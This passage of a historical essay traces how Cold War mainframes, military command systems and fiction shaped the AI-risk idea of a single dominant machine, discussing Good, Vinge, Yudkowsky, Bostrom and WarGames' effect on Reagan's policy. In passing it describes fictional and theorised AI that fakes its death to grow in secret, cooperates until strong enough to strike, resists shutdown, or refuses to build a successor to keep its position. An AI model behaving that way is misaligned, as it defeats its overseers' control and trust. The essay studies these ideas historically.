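The "computer utility" proposals of the 1960s went some way towards the idea of one central computer. In 1961 the AI researcher John McCarthy suggested in a lecture at MIT that companies might one day sell computing as a public utility, like the telephone service. Homes and offices would have terminals, and a few very large computers would do the work. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian engineer, wrote a book about the idea in 1966. Even these optimistic forecasts had everyone depending on central computers. But regulated businesses, probably several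 of them, would run the computers, which would not control how people lived.

### SAGE

The US Air Force had a different reason to centralise. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and a bomber could fly from one radar's range into the next before people had finished relaying its position by telephone. The Air Force responded with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which operated from 1958 until the early 1980s.

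Radar stations on land, at sea and in aircraft sent their readings over telephone lines and radio to more than 20 direction centres, most of them in windowless concrete blocks. A computer in each centre combined the readings into tracks and drew them on screens. An operator could point a light gun, a hand-held sensor, at a track to call up more information. The operators decided whether an aircraft was friendly, partly by comparing its track with filed flight plans. They also chose which fighters or missiles to send. The computer then worked out an interception course and could transmit it straight to the fighter's autopilot.

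Each centre normally had two identical IBM computers, so one could take over if the other failed. Together they weighed about 250 tons and contained tens of thousands of vacuum tubes. Most estimates put the cost of the whole system between $8 billion and $12 billion in 1960s prices, far more than the United States had spent on building the first atomic bombs.

SAGE already had much of what Colossus has in Jones's novel, including sensors across a continent and a direct line from the computer to the weapons. It differed in two ways that matter for the common-cause view. People decided whether to attack, which is why the name includes "semi-automatic". SAGE was also spread across some 20 direction centres, and if one went down, its neighbours were supposed to cover its area. A novelist who took SAGE as a model still had to remove the operators and merge the centres into one.

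### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise caused screens at NORAD to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations that would have picked up real missiles, and those stations had detected nothing. Fighters took off, but nobody ordered a counterattack. Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's *The Closed World* makes the system sound more automatic than it was. In its account, the United States was four minutes from nuclear war and its defences had "tripped into retaliation mode" before frantic officers found a training tape still mounted on a drive.

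On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, displays at the headquarters in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a chip worth less than a dollar in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. The equipment regularly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the broken chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

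These alarms came too late to influence Jones, Ellison or Kubrick, but they preceded *WarGames* and *The Terminator*. They differed from the failures in the stories because the computers had no aims of their own. A machine reported false information, and people with other sources decided not to believe it. In the *Colossus* film, according to Hackaday, a website about electronics, the government gives the computer control of the missiles to eliminate human error, whereas in 1979 and 1980 people caught the computers' errors.

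### Paul Edwards and the closed world

Edwards gave the fullest account of what military computing and these films have in common. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that American strategy shaped the design of computers, which made the strategy seem practical. American leaders came to see the whole globe as one system that they could watch and control from the centre. He borrows the term "closed world" from criticism of Shakespeare, where it describes a play confined to a place such as a castle, typically with a siege as its plot, in contrast to the "green world" of forests and meadows.

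His main example is Operation Igloo White, an American bombing campaign in Laos from 1967 to 1972. Aircraft dropped sensors that looked like twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. When a sensor picked up engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, a moving white "worm" appeared on a screen in Thailand. IBM computers there calculated its course, guided jets to the right square on the map, and could release the bombs. The process usually took no more than five minutes.

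The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate report pointed out that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. North Vietnamese forces had been fooling the sensors with tape recordings of trucks and bags of urine. The campaign cost around $1 billion a year but did not stop the supplies, and North Vietnam launched a major offensive with tanks in 1972.

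Centralisation also had a protective purpose. Edwards quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who lists the 1950s fear of an accidental nuclear war among its causes. Washington wanted control that could not fail, and in 1962 it set up a worldwide command system for its nuclear forces. When Jones's politicians hand over control in *Colossus*, they take this real policy of centralised, reliable command to its extreme.

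The closed world explains the setting of these stories but not why the computer has a will. Edwards explains that with a second idea, "cyborg discourse", the habit of describing minds as computers and computers as minds. Newspapers in the 1950s regularly called computers "giant brains". Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them, and Edwards thinks this came true much sooner. A writer who combined the closed world with cyborg discourse would get a brain that sees everything and controls the weapons.

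In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards (1995) finds the enclosed, computer-controlled world and the machine-like human most fully combined in *The Terminator*. Skynet is "hooked into everything", and nearly all the action takes place indoors, in vehicles or in dark streets. Only two scenes have a natural setting, and in the second Sarah Connor drives off towards the mountains. The resistance fighter Reese is as single-minded as the robot he is fighting. Edwards discusses the film alongside news of the time about warning-system failures, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, and a Pentagon programme that proposed autonomous weapons.

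Parallels of this kind show that the film suited 1984, but not what Cameron had in mind, and Edwards offers no testimony from him. Edwards also doesn't fully support the common-cause view. He argues that facts about military computing made the fiction believable and that the fiction in turn gave "credibility and coherence" to the military projects. If he is right, the stories were also a cause, at least of what officials and voters thought possible. His subject is American strategy and ideas about the mind, so applying his argument to later writers on AI risk extends it beyond what he studied.

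### Real computers in the stories

The physical evidence of the common cause is easiest to see on film. According to the credits of *Colossus*, Control Data Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, supplied about $4.8 million worth of equipment. Hackaday reports a rumour that the company had the machines guarded, put climate control on the sound stage and banned smoking and drinking near them. Some of the consoles may have been altered IBM panels. Audiences saw the sort of installation that a large organisation would have bought.

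According to Garfinkel's *Happy Birthday, HAL* (1997), Clarke and Kubrick wanted HAL to be as advanced as a computer could plausibly be in 2001. Their advisers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, and Good. Clarke objected to the lip-reading scene because he thought no computer would ever be able to lip-read, but Kubrick kept it for the drama. Wolfram notices IBM's name on an instrument panel and on the controls of a spacesuit, and points out that nobody in the film has a personal computer. The experts helped to imagine one computer for the whole ship, which was how organisations used computers in 1968. Their involvement also weakens the strict common-cause view, which holds that film-makers and experts drew independently on the same hardware.

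The power switch also depends on this kind of hardware, because a person can pull the plug only on a machine that is in one place and has one power supply. The *Colossus* film opens with a long scene without dialogue in which Forbin, alone inside the computer, switches it on. Bowman does the reverse when he shuts HAL down from inside its memory room. Colossus's moat and reactor and HAL's locked doors would be pointless if the programs had copies elsewhere.

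### Did Jones work at Bletchley Park?

Jones's novel *Colossus* shares its name with a computer that British codebreakers used at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The machine dated from 1943, and one version had 2,400 vacuum tubes. Hackaday's article claims that Jones worked with computers in Britain during the war and "undoubtedly" took the name from that machine. A reader's comment below the article says he was a high-ranking naval official who worked at Bletchley. Neither gives a source, so the link between the novel and real military computing is unconfirmed. The reviewer at Sci-fi interfaces found very little information about Jones.

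The British government kept the real Colossus secret until the mid-1970s. If Jones knew about it, he used an official secret as the title of his 1966 novel. This is possible, but "colossus" is also an ordinary word for something enormous and an obvious name for a computer the size of a mountain. The Bletchley story is a rumour without a service record or a statement from Jones to support it.

Even if Jones knew of the wartime Colossus, it could have given him the name but not the plot, because it helped to break codes and controlled no weapons. The evidence linking Bletchley to the theory of AI risk is much better, because Good worked there as Turing's statistical assistant. He had seen some of the first electronic computers in use about 20 years before he wrote about machines that design better machines.

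### After the mainframe

If the hardware of the 1960s produced the image of one central computer, the image should be rarer before mainframes and should change after them. The evidence only moderately supports the first prediction. In 1926 Hamilton wrote about an artificial brain that commanded robots. *Manacle-Forged Minds*, an article from 1974, connects AM and HAL with much older legends about humans who trespass on the powers of God, and the writer John Menick traces the lonely scientist and his computer back to *Frankenstein*. These traditions explain the machine's revolt better than computer hardware does, but they do not explain why the machine is a defence installation. Writers also did not have to imagine computers as central. In Leinster's 1946 story about Joe, ordinary families have home computers connected to a shared store of information.

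The second prediction is about the 1970s and after, when computers became small and cheap and telephone lines began to connect them. The critical essay *Colossus* treats Sargent's film as an early sign of the change. The film was released a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the American research network that led to the internet, and in it disaster follows when two computers communicate. But Jones had written that plot three years before ARPANET, so the network cannot have suggested it to him.

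Later stories moved the machine out of its mountain. The program in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) lives on other people's computers. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has a national data network but no ruling machine, and a fugitive programmer releases a self-copying program that makes the government's secrets public. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), most of the world's computers belong to one network, and corporations have replaced governments as the main powers. In Robert Harris's *The Fear Index* (2011), the dangerous machine belongs to a hedge fund. Its inventor attacks it with an axe, but the software has already spread to other servers.

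The *Terminator* series went the same way, though not steadily. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), John Connor reaches the bunker where he expects to find Skynet's core, but it is only a fallout shelter. Skynet is software running on millions of ordinary computers, so it has no core to destroy. Yet *Terminator Salvation* (2009) gives it a headquarters in San Francisco, and in *Terminator Genisys* (2015) the heroes again have a building to destroy.

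The hardware in the stories changed, and often the owner did too, much as the common-cause view predicts. Most stories still had only one mind. P-1, the Skynet of 2003 and the hedge fund's program each run in many places and pursue a single aim. *Neuromancer* ends with two artificial intelligences merging, much as Colossus and Guardian do. Gibson's sequel *Count Zero* (1986) is an exception, because the merged mind has broken up into several.

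Hardware alone does not easily explain *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, because both came out after personal computers had gone on sale. Edwards notes how many small machines appear in *The Terminator*, including answering machines, Walkmans and personal computers, yet the villain is still a central defence system. Military institutions explain this better than the price of computers does, because command over nuclear weapons was as centralised as ever in 1984, even though families could buy their own computers.

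### One agent without a mainframe

Writers on AI risk made the same adjustment as the novelists. Vinge and Bostrom both allowed for a superintelligence spread over a network. The idea of a single set of goals remained, and it does not depend on having one machine. The spread of computers therefore does not refute the single-agent picture, although it removes the simplest way of stopping the agent.

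Another reason to expect a single dominant system is economic and resembles Grosch's argument. If computing power rises with the square of price, whoever spends the most on computing gets a more than proportionate share of the work. The single-agent picture needs something similar for AI research, where a small lead would have to turn into a larger one. Grosch compared the prices of machines on sale at the same time, while Good described machines that improve their successors, so the failure of Grosch's law is not evidence against Good's claim. It does show how quickly an advantage of scale can vanish, since the law was a fair approximation in the 1950s and researchers could find no sign of it by 1987.

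Cold War strategy may have had a more lasting influence than Cold War computers. Only the United States had the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, and strategists spent the following decades asking whether either side could again get so far ahead that the other had no answer. The idea of "decisive power" in the single-agent picture is similar. Strategic thinking could therefore have shaped both the fiction and the single-agent picture, independently of the hardware, but the resemblance alone is not proof, because traders and generals worried about unbeatable leads long before 1945.

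The common-cause view has the most trouble explaining the 1990s. Bostrom wrote his 1997 essay after the end of the Soviet Union, when millions of people owned computers. A writer extrapolating only from the machines around him would have started with many small computers owned by different people. By then the idea of a single agent must have had some other source of support, either older books and films or an argument that does not mention hardware.

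More recently, computing has partly returned to the pattern of the 1960s. A few companies train the largest AI models in enormous data centres, and millions of people use them over a network, much as McCarthy suggested. This came too late to explain the AI risk writing of the 1990s. It also does not settle whether there will be one agent, because a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model for customers with conflicting aims, and competing companies run their own data centres.

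## The case that fiction shaped the single-agent picture

Older books and films may be why writers on AI risk still pictured one dominant machine in the 1990s. Showing this requires evidence of what particular writers had read or watched, when, and what they took from it.

The evidence comes in three grades. The weakest is a mere likeness, where only a resemblance connects the story and the theory. The next is a documented contact, where a record shows that the theorist knew the story or worked with the person who told it. The strongest is a stated debt, where the theorist says that a story gave him an idea or changed one he already had. Dates matter too, because a scientist who advises a film-maker after publishing his theory cannot have got the theory from the film.

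The case looks promising at first, because the main theorists were connected and fiction keeps turning up among them. Turing and Good worked together during the war. Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, argued with people about Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky in turn seems to have had much influence on Bostrom, according to the AI researcher Yorick Wilks, or Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

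In a 1951 talk, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This documented link to fiction predates all the famous supreme computers. But Butler was worried about machines in general. In an 1863 article that lukeprog quotes, he described them as a rising race that would succeed humanity, and he wanted people to destroy "every machine of every sort". Turing could therefore have got the idea of a takeover from Butler, but not the idea of a single ruler.

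### Good and the reluctant computer

Good wrote more directly about fiction than Turing did. After describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, Good wrote that it was curious how seldom anyone made the point "outside of science fiction", and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Elsewhere in the paper he called his remarks on the social effects of such machines "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Barrat reprints this passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

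Good must have known some science fiction that made the point, or he could not have compared the genre with everything else. This is documented contact but not a stated debt, because he said that others had the idea too without saying that he got it from them.

He then mentioned a plot in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of a job. He did not name the story. One candidate is "Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, which Ptak (2011) found in the July 1956 issue of *Computers and Automation*, the magazine that later printed Ascher's survey. In the story, a computer called SUPERVAC works perfectly until its operators ask it for the detailed design of its "superior successor". It behaves erratically for about 12 hours, then replies that it has an excellent position and does not wish to give it up.

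Good published an article in the same magazine in 1959, so he could easily have seen the story. The match is still a guess, because the joke is an obvious one to make about a clever machine and another writer may have made it.

The plot raises a difficulty for the intelligence explosion, which relies on each machine being willing to build its replacement. Good had addressed this three years earlier, without mentioning a story, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger".

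That answer changes what the explosion looks like. If each machine designs the next, the later machines may not share the aims of the earlier ones. A machine that keeps improving itself remains one agent as it grows, which is much closer to the single-agent picture. So a comic story about a computer that wanted to keep its job might have pushed Good from imagining a series of machines towards imagining a single one.

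This is the most specific influence that anyone could claim for fiction in Good's work, but the claim is fragile. Good would have had to read the story before 1962 and get the idea of the problem from it. A statistician who had spent years discussing intelligent machines could have thought of a selfish one by himself. Even if the claim is true, SUPERVAC is unlike Colossus because it controls nothing, threatens nobody and refuses to start the explosion.

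### Where Good said the idea came from

Good gave a different account of what led him to write the paper. Barrat reports that in a 1996 interview with the statistician David Banks, a former pupil, Good said it was his work on artificial neural networks. These are programs or machines, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn by changing the strength of the connections through which simple units pass signals. Good had read a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how neurons might learn, and IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had based on Hebb's ideas. Good thought such a network was as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

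The paper supports this account. Good wrote in its introduction that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that the paper would offer a modified version of Hebb's theory of the brain. The famous paragraph about the intelligence explosion is a small part of a paper mostly about how thinking works.

Good's lecture at IBM's research centre is even better evidence, because it does not rely on his later memory. The title page gives the date as 2 June 1959 and his employer as the Royal Naval Scientific Service. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) said that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the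 important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

Barrat dates IBM's request to 1960 and traces the idea of the intelligence explosion to the talks of 1962, but the lecture shows that Good had the idea, the name and the worry about extinction by 1959. The timing also fits his account of neural networks, since he was lecturing about perceptrons when he described the explosion.

Neural networks may not be the whole explanation, however. In the 1962 chapter Good wrote of an "explosive development in science", and a note to this phrase cites his IBM lecture and a page from the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951. Rosenblatt did not build the Perceptron until 1957, so if Good was already thinking along these lines in 1951, he had some earlier source. Conversation is an obvious possibility, since Barrat says that Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley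 Park. John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, had a similar idea. In 1949 he lectured on automata that build automata more complex than themselves, and said that the process could become "explosive" above a certain level of complexity. Those lectures were not published until 1966, so Good probably did not take the word from them.

Fiction might still have been a background influence on Good. But he reached a central idea by 1959, perhaps earlier, and his colleagues, a commission from IBM and a theory of the brain are all better documented as influences on it than any novel.

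### One oracle for the United Nations

The 1962 chapter, which appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited, also contains the best evidence against simple borrowing from fiction. He proposed building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard, then spending much more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a much larger and cheaper one.

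Good wanted the advanced machines to communicate so that they could act as one machine and avoid the slow talk that holds up human committees. If the communication were close enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He thought it desirable to have eventually only one of these "oracles", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

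He then imagined that the first two were American and Russian. They might hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. "This is a possible route to world government," he wrote, adding, "Oracles of the world unite!" He guessed that the date would be 1978.

Good's idea is very close to the merger of Colossus and Guardian in Jones's novel, and he published it four years earlier. If either man borrowed from the other, it was Jones. But unless Jones left some record of having read Good's chapter, the resemblance alone doesn't show that he borrowed from it. Both men were British and wrote when summits and satellites were in the news, so a common source explains the resemblance at least as well.

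Good arrived at a single machine for his own reasons. He thought that communication would be cheap and that separate machines might fight. Jones imagined a merger that enslaves everyone, while Good hoped a merger would end the Cold War. His 1965 paper opens with the same hope, stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He completed the text well before Jones's novel came out. According to a note by Good reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he finished a first draft in April 1963 and the final version in May 1964.

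In 1970, the year Sargent's film came out, Good was still looking to computers for peace. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed a "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. It also called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. The article divides computers into 13 generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive.

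Good became much more pessimistic. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he wrote a short third-person autobiography, which Barrat later got from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his first sentence should be "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

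All four famous computers had appeared by then, so the films could have changed his mind. But the reason he gave was competition between countries, a problem he had been trying to solve with computers since 1962. It seems more likely that he lost faith in that solution than that the films changed his mind.

### Kubrick's advisers

Good's work on *2001*, one of the four stories, is the best-known link between the founders of AI risk and a fictional supreme computer. Kubrick consulted him about computing and artificial intelligence, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. But this link runs from the theory to the film, which came out three years after Good's paper.

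Good may have explained his theory of the intelligence explosion to Kubrick, but Kubrick did not use it in the plot of *2001*. HAL designs no successor and does not become more intelligent during the voyage.

HAL could have influenced Good's 1970 paper, which explained why switching off an ultraintelligent machine might be harder than people thought. The film had shown an astronaut disconnecting a computer two years earlier. But Good didn't need HAL to raise the subject. Turing had already mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient in 1951, in a remark that Wilks quotes, and Good was answering people who had suggested the same thing. Good's machine also protects itself by arranging to have loyal operators and then replacing them with robots, whereas HAL locks an astronaut out of the ship.

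Minsky, Kubrick's other well-known AI adviser, had an even closer connection with science fiction. In 1984 he wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a novella by Vinge in which the mysterious enemy turns out to be a single program that has grown in secret on the computer network. But in 1966, before HAL or *True Names* appeared, he had published his own version of Good's point, writing that programs with a real capacity to improve themselves would begin "a rapid evolutionary process".

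### Vinge on both sides

Vinge was both a theorist and a novelist. He had published science fiction since the 1960s, and his 1993 essay on the Singularity is one of the founding documents of writing on AI risk. In it, he suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps felt "the first concrete impact" of superhuman intelligence.

He meant that it had spoiled their plots. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and by the 1980s their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable, an "opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set such developments millions of years ahead, but now even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to need characters beyond human understanding.

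On this account, thinking about technology changed the fiction. But Vinge was one of the writers who had run into the wall, so he was also describing how he came to the subject. None of the others came closer to stating a debt to fiction in a theoretical work. His debt was to the practice of writing science fiction, and he did not credit any particular story about a computer ruler.

His bibliography gives some idea of his reading. Its list of "Other Sources", separate from the numbered references, includes ten works of fiction, two of them his own. None of the stories about the four famous supreme computers is on the list. It does include Asimov's "Runaround", about a robot caught between two of the Laws of Robotics, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which a biologist's modified cells become intelligent. It also includes Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*, in which the people of Earth have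 merged into one mind. The closest to a supreme computer story is *The End of Man?*, which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published under a pseudonym. Other editions are titled *The Tale of the Big Computer*.

Vinge's bibliography is good evidence that he knew the stories it lists, but poor evidence of which ones influenced him. Still, the stories fit his essay. They include superhuman minds made of cells, people and networks as well as computers, and the essay describes four routes to the Singularity, most of which do not involve a separate machine. As far as fiction influenced Vinge, it seems to have given him more possibilities to consider than the one in the single-agent picture.

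Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

### Yudkowsky and the man who was not there

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* contains the clearest example of a novel affecting a serious discussion of AI, and he presents the example as a criticism of himself. Most of the essay warns against using films and novels in this way.

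During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone said that Vinge did not seem to expect much extra intelligence from connecting brains to computers. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most technologically advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* but does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was talking about Blumenthal as if he were real. All anyone could properly say was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected.

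The story counts as a documented contact, and it is stronger than most because it shows how a novel can enter an argument. Neither speaker believed the book was true, but they used its characters as examples because both remembered them, and for a moment the debate was about the examples. If people as interested in good reasoning as Yudkowsky could do this, others probably did it without noticing, and those cases would not have been recorded.

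The anecdote, however, is about brain implants and a novel by Vinge. Vinge wrote fiction partly to work out his ideas about technology, so someone who read *Marooned in Realtime* was reading a theorist. This makes it much easier to believe that fiction influenced AI risk writing, but only in the case of Vinge's fiction. Showing that Yudkowsky pictured a single agent because of Colossus or Skynet would require a different anecdote.

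The main weakness of the case so far is that the documents don't name *Colossus* or "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which enter this history only when someone looks back for precursors. Fiction was in real contact with the theory from Turing onwards, but the works that the documents name are Butler's novel about machines in general, an unidentified story about a computer that wanted to keep its job, and Vinge's own fiction.

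### The timeline of 2012

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, posted a timeline on LessWrong under the username lukeprog. It lists the first appearance of each significant new idea about AI as a possible catastrophe, up to 1993. The timeline includes novels alongside scientific papers and credits several of the ideas to fiction.

He included Williamson's "With Folded Hands" as an example of a kind-sounding instruction with a terrible result, and *Colossus* as an example of an arms race that ends in a singleton. He credited Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* with even more. P-1 works out how to improve its own intelligence, seeks resources and its own survival, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. He identified this last behavior with what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and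 strikes when it is strong enough.

To someone arguing for influence, this looks like an admission by the head of the leading AI risk organisation of the time, but the timeline shows only which work came first. Showing influence would require evidence that the later writer encountered the earlier work, directly or through someone else, before he got the idea from another source.

The comments below the timeline make transmission look less likely. When Wei Dai, another forum member, doubted that the history was worth the time, lukeprog replied that one reason for the project was the remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him. He said he found none, because he had already learned every idea in those old books and papers from other people or thought of it himself.

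His reply leaves open whether later theorists had the ideas independently of the novels. Ideas from the novels may also have reached them through conversation, even if they never read the books, and that would still be transmission. The place to look for such conversations is the extropians mailing list, where from 1991 people interested in future technology, eventually including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, discussed many of these ideas before publishing them. Its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Wei Dai found that the archive went back to 1996, but the first five years remain closed. A remark from those years such as "this is just like P-1" would be stronger evidence of transmission than any resemblance between that novel and Bostrom's book.

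Good's work shows that an idea can come first without influencing later writers. He published his argument about the power switch in an academic journal in 1970, where researchers could find it far more easily than an idea in an old paperback. Yet apparently nobody cited the article for its discussion of machine superintelligence until lukeprog and a colleague, Anna Salamon, did so in 2012. By then, other writers had worked out for themselves why an AI might resist shutdown.

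People who know the theory may also read it back into the novels. According to the timeline, one of the two computers in *Colossus* "self-improves enough to take control of the planet". In Jones's plot, though, the better computer comes only after the takeover. Someone who already believed in the intelligence explosion could easily remember the book as a story about one. Such misreadings would make the novels seem closer to the theory than they are.

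### Cade's argument

Cade's non-fiction book, which the timeline pairs with *Colossus* from the same year, is more helpful. In the long passage that lukeprog quotes, Cade's argument leads to a single world ruler without relying on a character like Colossus.

Cade argued that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, and that a nation that had paid for one would want to use it fully, which meant letting it decide questions of national policy. The government would then face what he called an "awful dilemma". Restricting the information the machine received would prevent it from making good political and economic decisions, but setting no restrictions would hand it control of the country.

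A government might accept worse decisions to keep control. Cade thought competition would prevent this, because a nation led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would quickly come to dominate the world. He expected someone to build one sooner or later, perhaps in a country "more accustomed to iron dictatorships". Other nations would then have to do the same or submit, until one authority ruled the Earth.

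Cade's argument is much easier to criticise than a plot. He assumed that more information always improves the machine's decisions, and that better decisions lead quickly to world domination. He also moved from many nations with machines to a single authority without explaining why two or three could not remain in balance. His argument depends on what governments would do under pressure from one another, and does not require the machine to want power or even to redesign itself.

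Cade and Jones published in the same year, so neither is likely to have drawn on the other's finished book. Counting Good's summit of 1962, three versions of a machine at the head of the world appeared in Britain within four years, two of them in non-fiction. This sort of cluster fits a common cause better than it fits the novel being the source, since the theorists ought then to have come after the novel.

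### What the critics say

Some critics of AI risk writing treat its debt to science fiction as obvious. Wilks, an artificial intelligence researcher who worked mainly on getting computers to understand language, made the most useful version of the charge because he named a particular machine. In a 2019 lecture at Gresham College in London, he argued that science fiction had been "a motivation" for the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

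Wilks's evidence is the resemblance between an AI that Bostrom describes and HAL 9000. Bostrom's AI strikes without warning, forms a singleton and begins to remake the world according to its own values. Wilks admitted that Bostrom mentions no science fiction at this point, but found it hard not to see HAL behind the passage. HAL, he said, was a singleton, was good at everything, learned to lip-read at superhuman speed, and had a final goal that the passengers did not know about.

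HAL is a poor match for Bostrom's scenario. It controls only one ship, so it is not a singleton, and its secret goal came from mission control. It attacks when the astronauts plan to disconnect it, whereas Bostrom's AI waits until it is strong enough to win. P-1 fits that pattern far better, but far fewer people have heard of it, so a critic looking for a fictional precursor will naturally think of HAL.

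Wilks also pointed to the book's tone. Bostrom printed several pictures of monsters carrying off women in flimsy dresses, which Wilks took as a sign of "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi". Bostrom may well have had that attraction. But as Wilks acknowledged, Bostrom used the pictures while telling readers that a superintelligence would not have that sort of goal, so they are evidence that he knew the old image and was arguing against it.

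Better-known critics attack a broader outlook. The novelist Charles Stross argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that technology billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they grew up on. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticizes Silicon Valley's hopes for space settlement and immortality along with its ideas about superintelligence. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, in a 2024 paper, trace the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by selective breeding, rather than to fiction. Even if a novel gave a billionaire his enthusiasm for Mars, that wouldn't show where Bostrom got his idea of the singleton.

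Wilks briefly mentioned another possible source. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that has the goal of making paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources to make more and more of them. Wilks compared this to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the tale of a magician's pupil who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Goethe's poem of that name dates from 1797. The paperclip machine is closer to Goethe's story than to Kubrick's, but resemblance alone doesn't show where an idea came from.

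## What rogue-computer stories have done to audiences, officials and AI models

Anyone who thinks that stories influenced Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky assumes that a story can change what an informed adult believes or does. This is easier to check for presidents than for theorists. Theorists seldom record what they watched and when, but a president's staff write down which films he sees and whom he meets, and many of his decisions are recorded in signed documents.

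### *WarGames* at the White House

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983 (White House, *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan*, 1983), the day after its release. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the film, had arranged the screening. He recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that as a child he passed round the hors d'oeuvres when the Reagans came to dinner at his parents' house.

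Mark Weinberg, a White House press officer who was in the room, remembers a silence at the end of the film. Nancy Reagan broke it by asking whether that could really happen. The president's doctor said it could because he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the hero uses the ring from a drink can to make a payphone work.

On the following Wednesday, Reagan met congressional leaders to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film and, since nobody had, told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

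Vessey's staff had passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham answered it and, according to Kaplan (2016), was also the main author of the policy that followed. After 15 months of memos, studies and working groups, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984.

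The diary confirms the screening and the meeting, but it lists only the subjects of meetings, not what people said. The account of Reagan's question to Vessey therefore depends on Kaplan's research, with some support from Weinberg. Weinberg also recalls that Reagan later brought up the film with members of Congress.

### The hacker and the computer

*WarGames* depicts two dangers, a teenage intruder and a computer, WOPR, that nobody can safely switch off. Only the intruder seems to have influenced policy.

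The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), described government computers and telephone links as highly vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access by foreign states, terrorists and criminals. It ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive data in proportion to the damage a leak could do. It made the director of the NSA the national manager for this work. The declassified text deals with people who steal information from computers and does not mention the film, a computer that acts on its own, or who should decide to launch missiles.

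The narrowing may have begun with Reagan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* gives the fuller version of his question, taken from Kaplan, in which he also asked whether someone could break into "our most sensitive computers".

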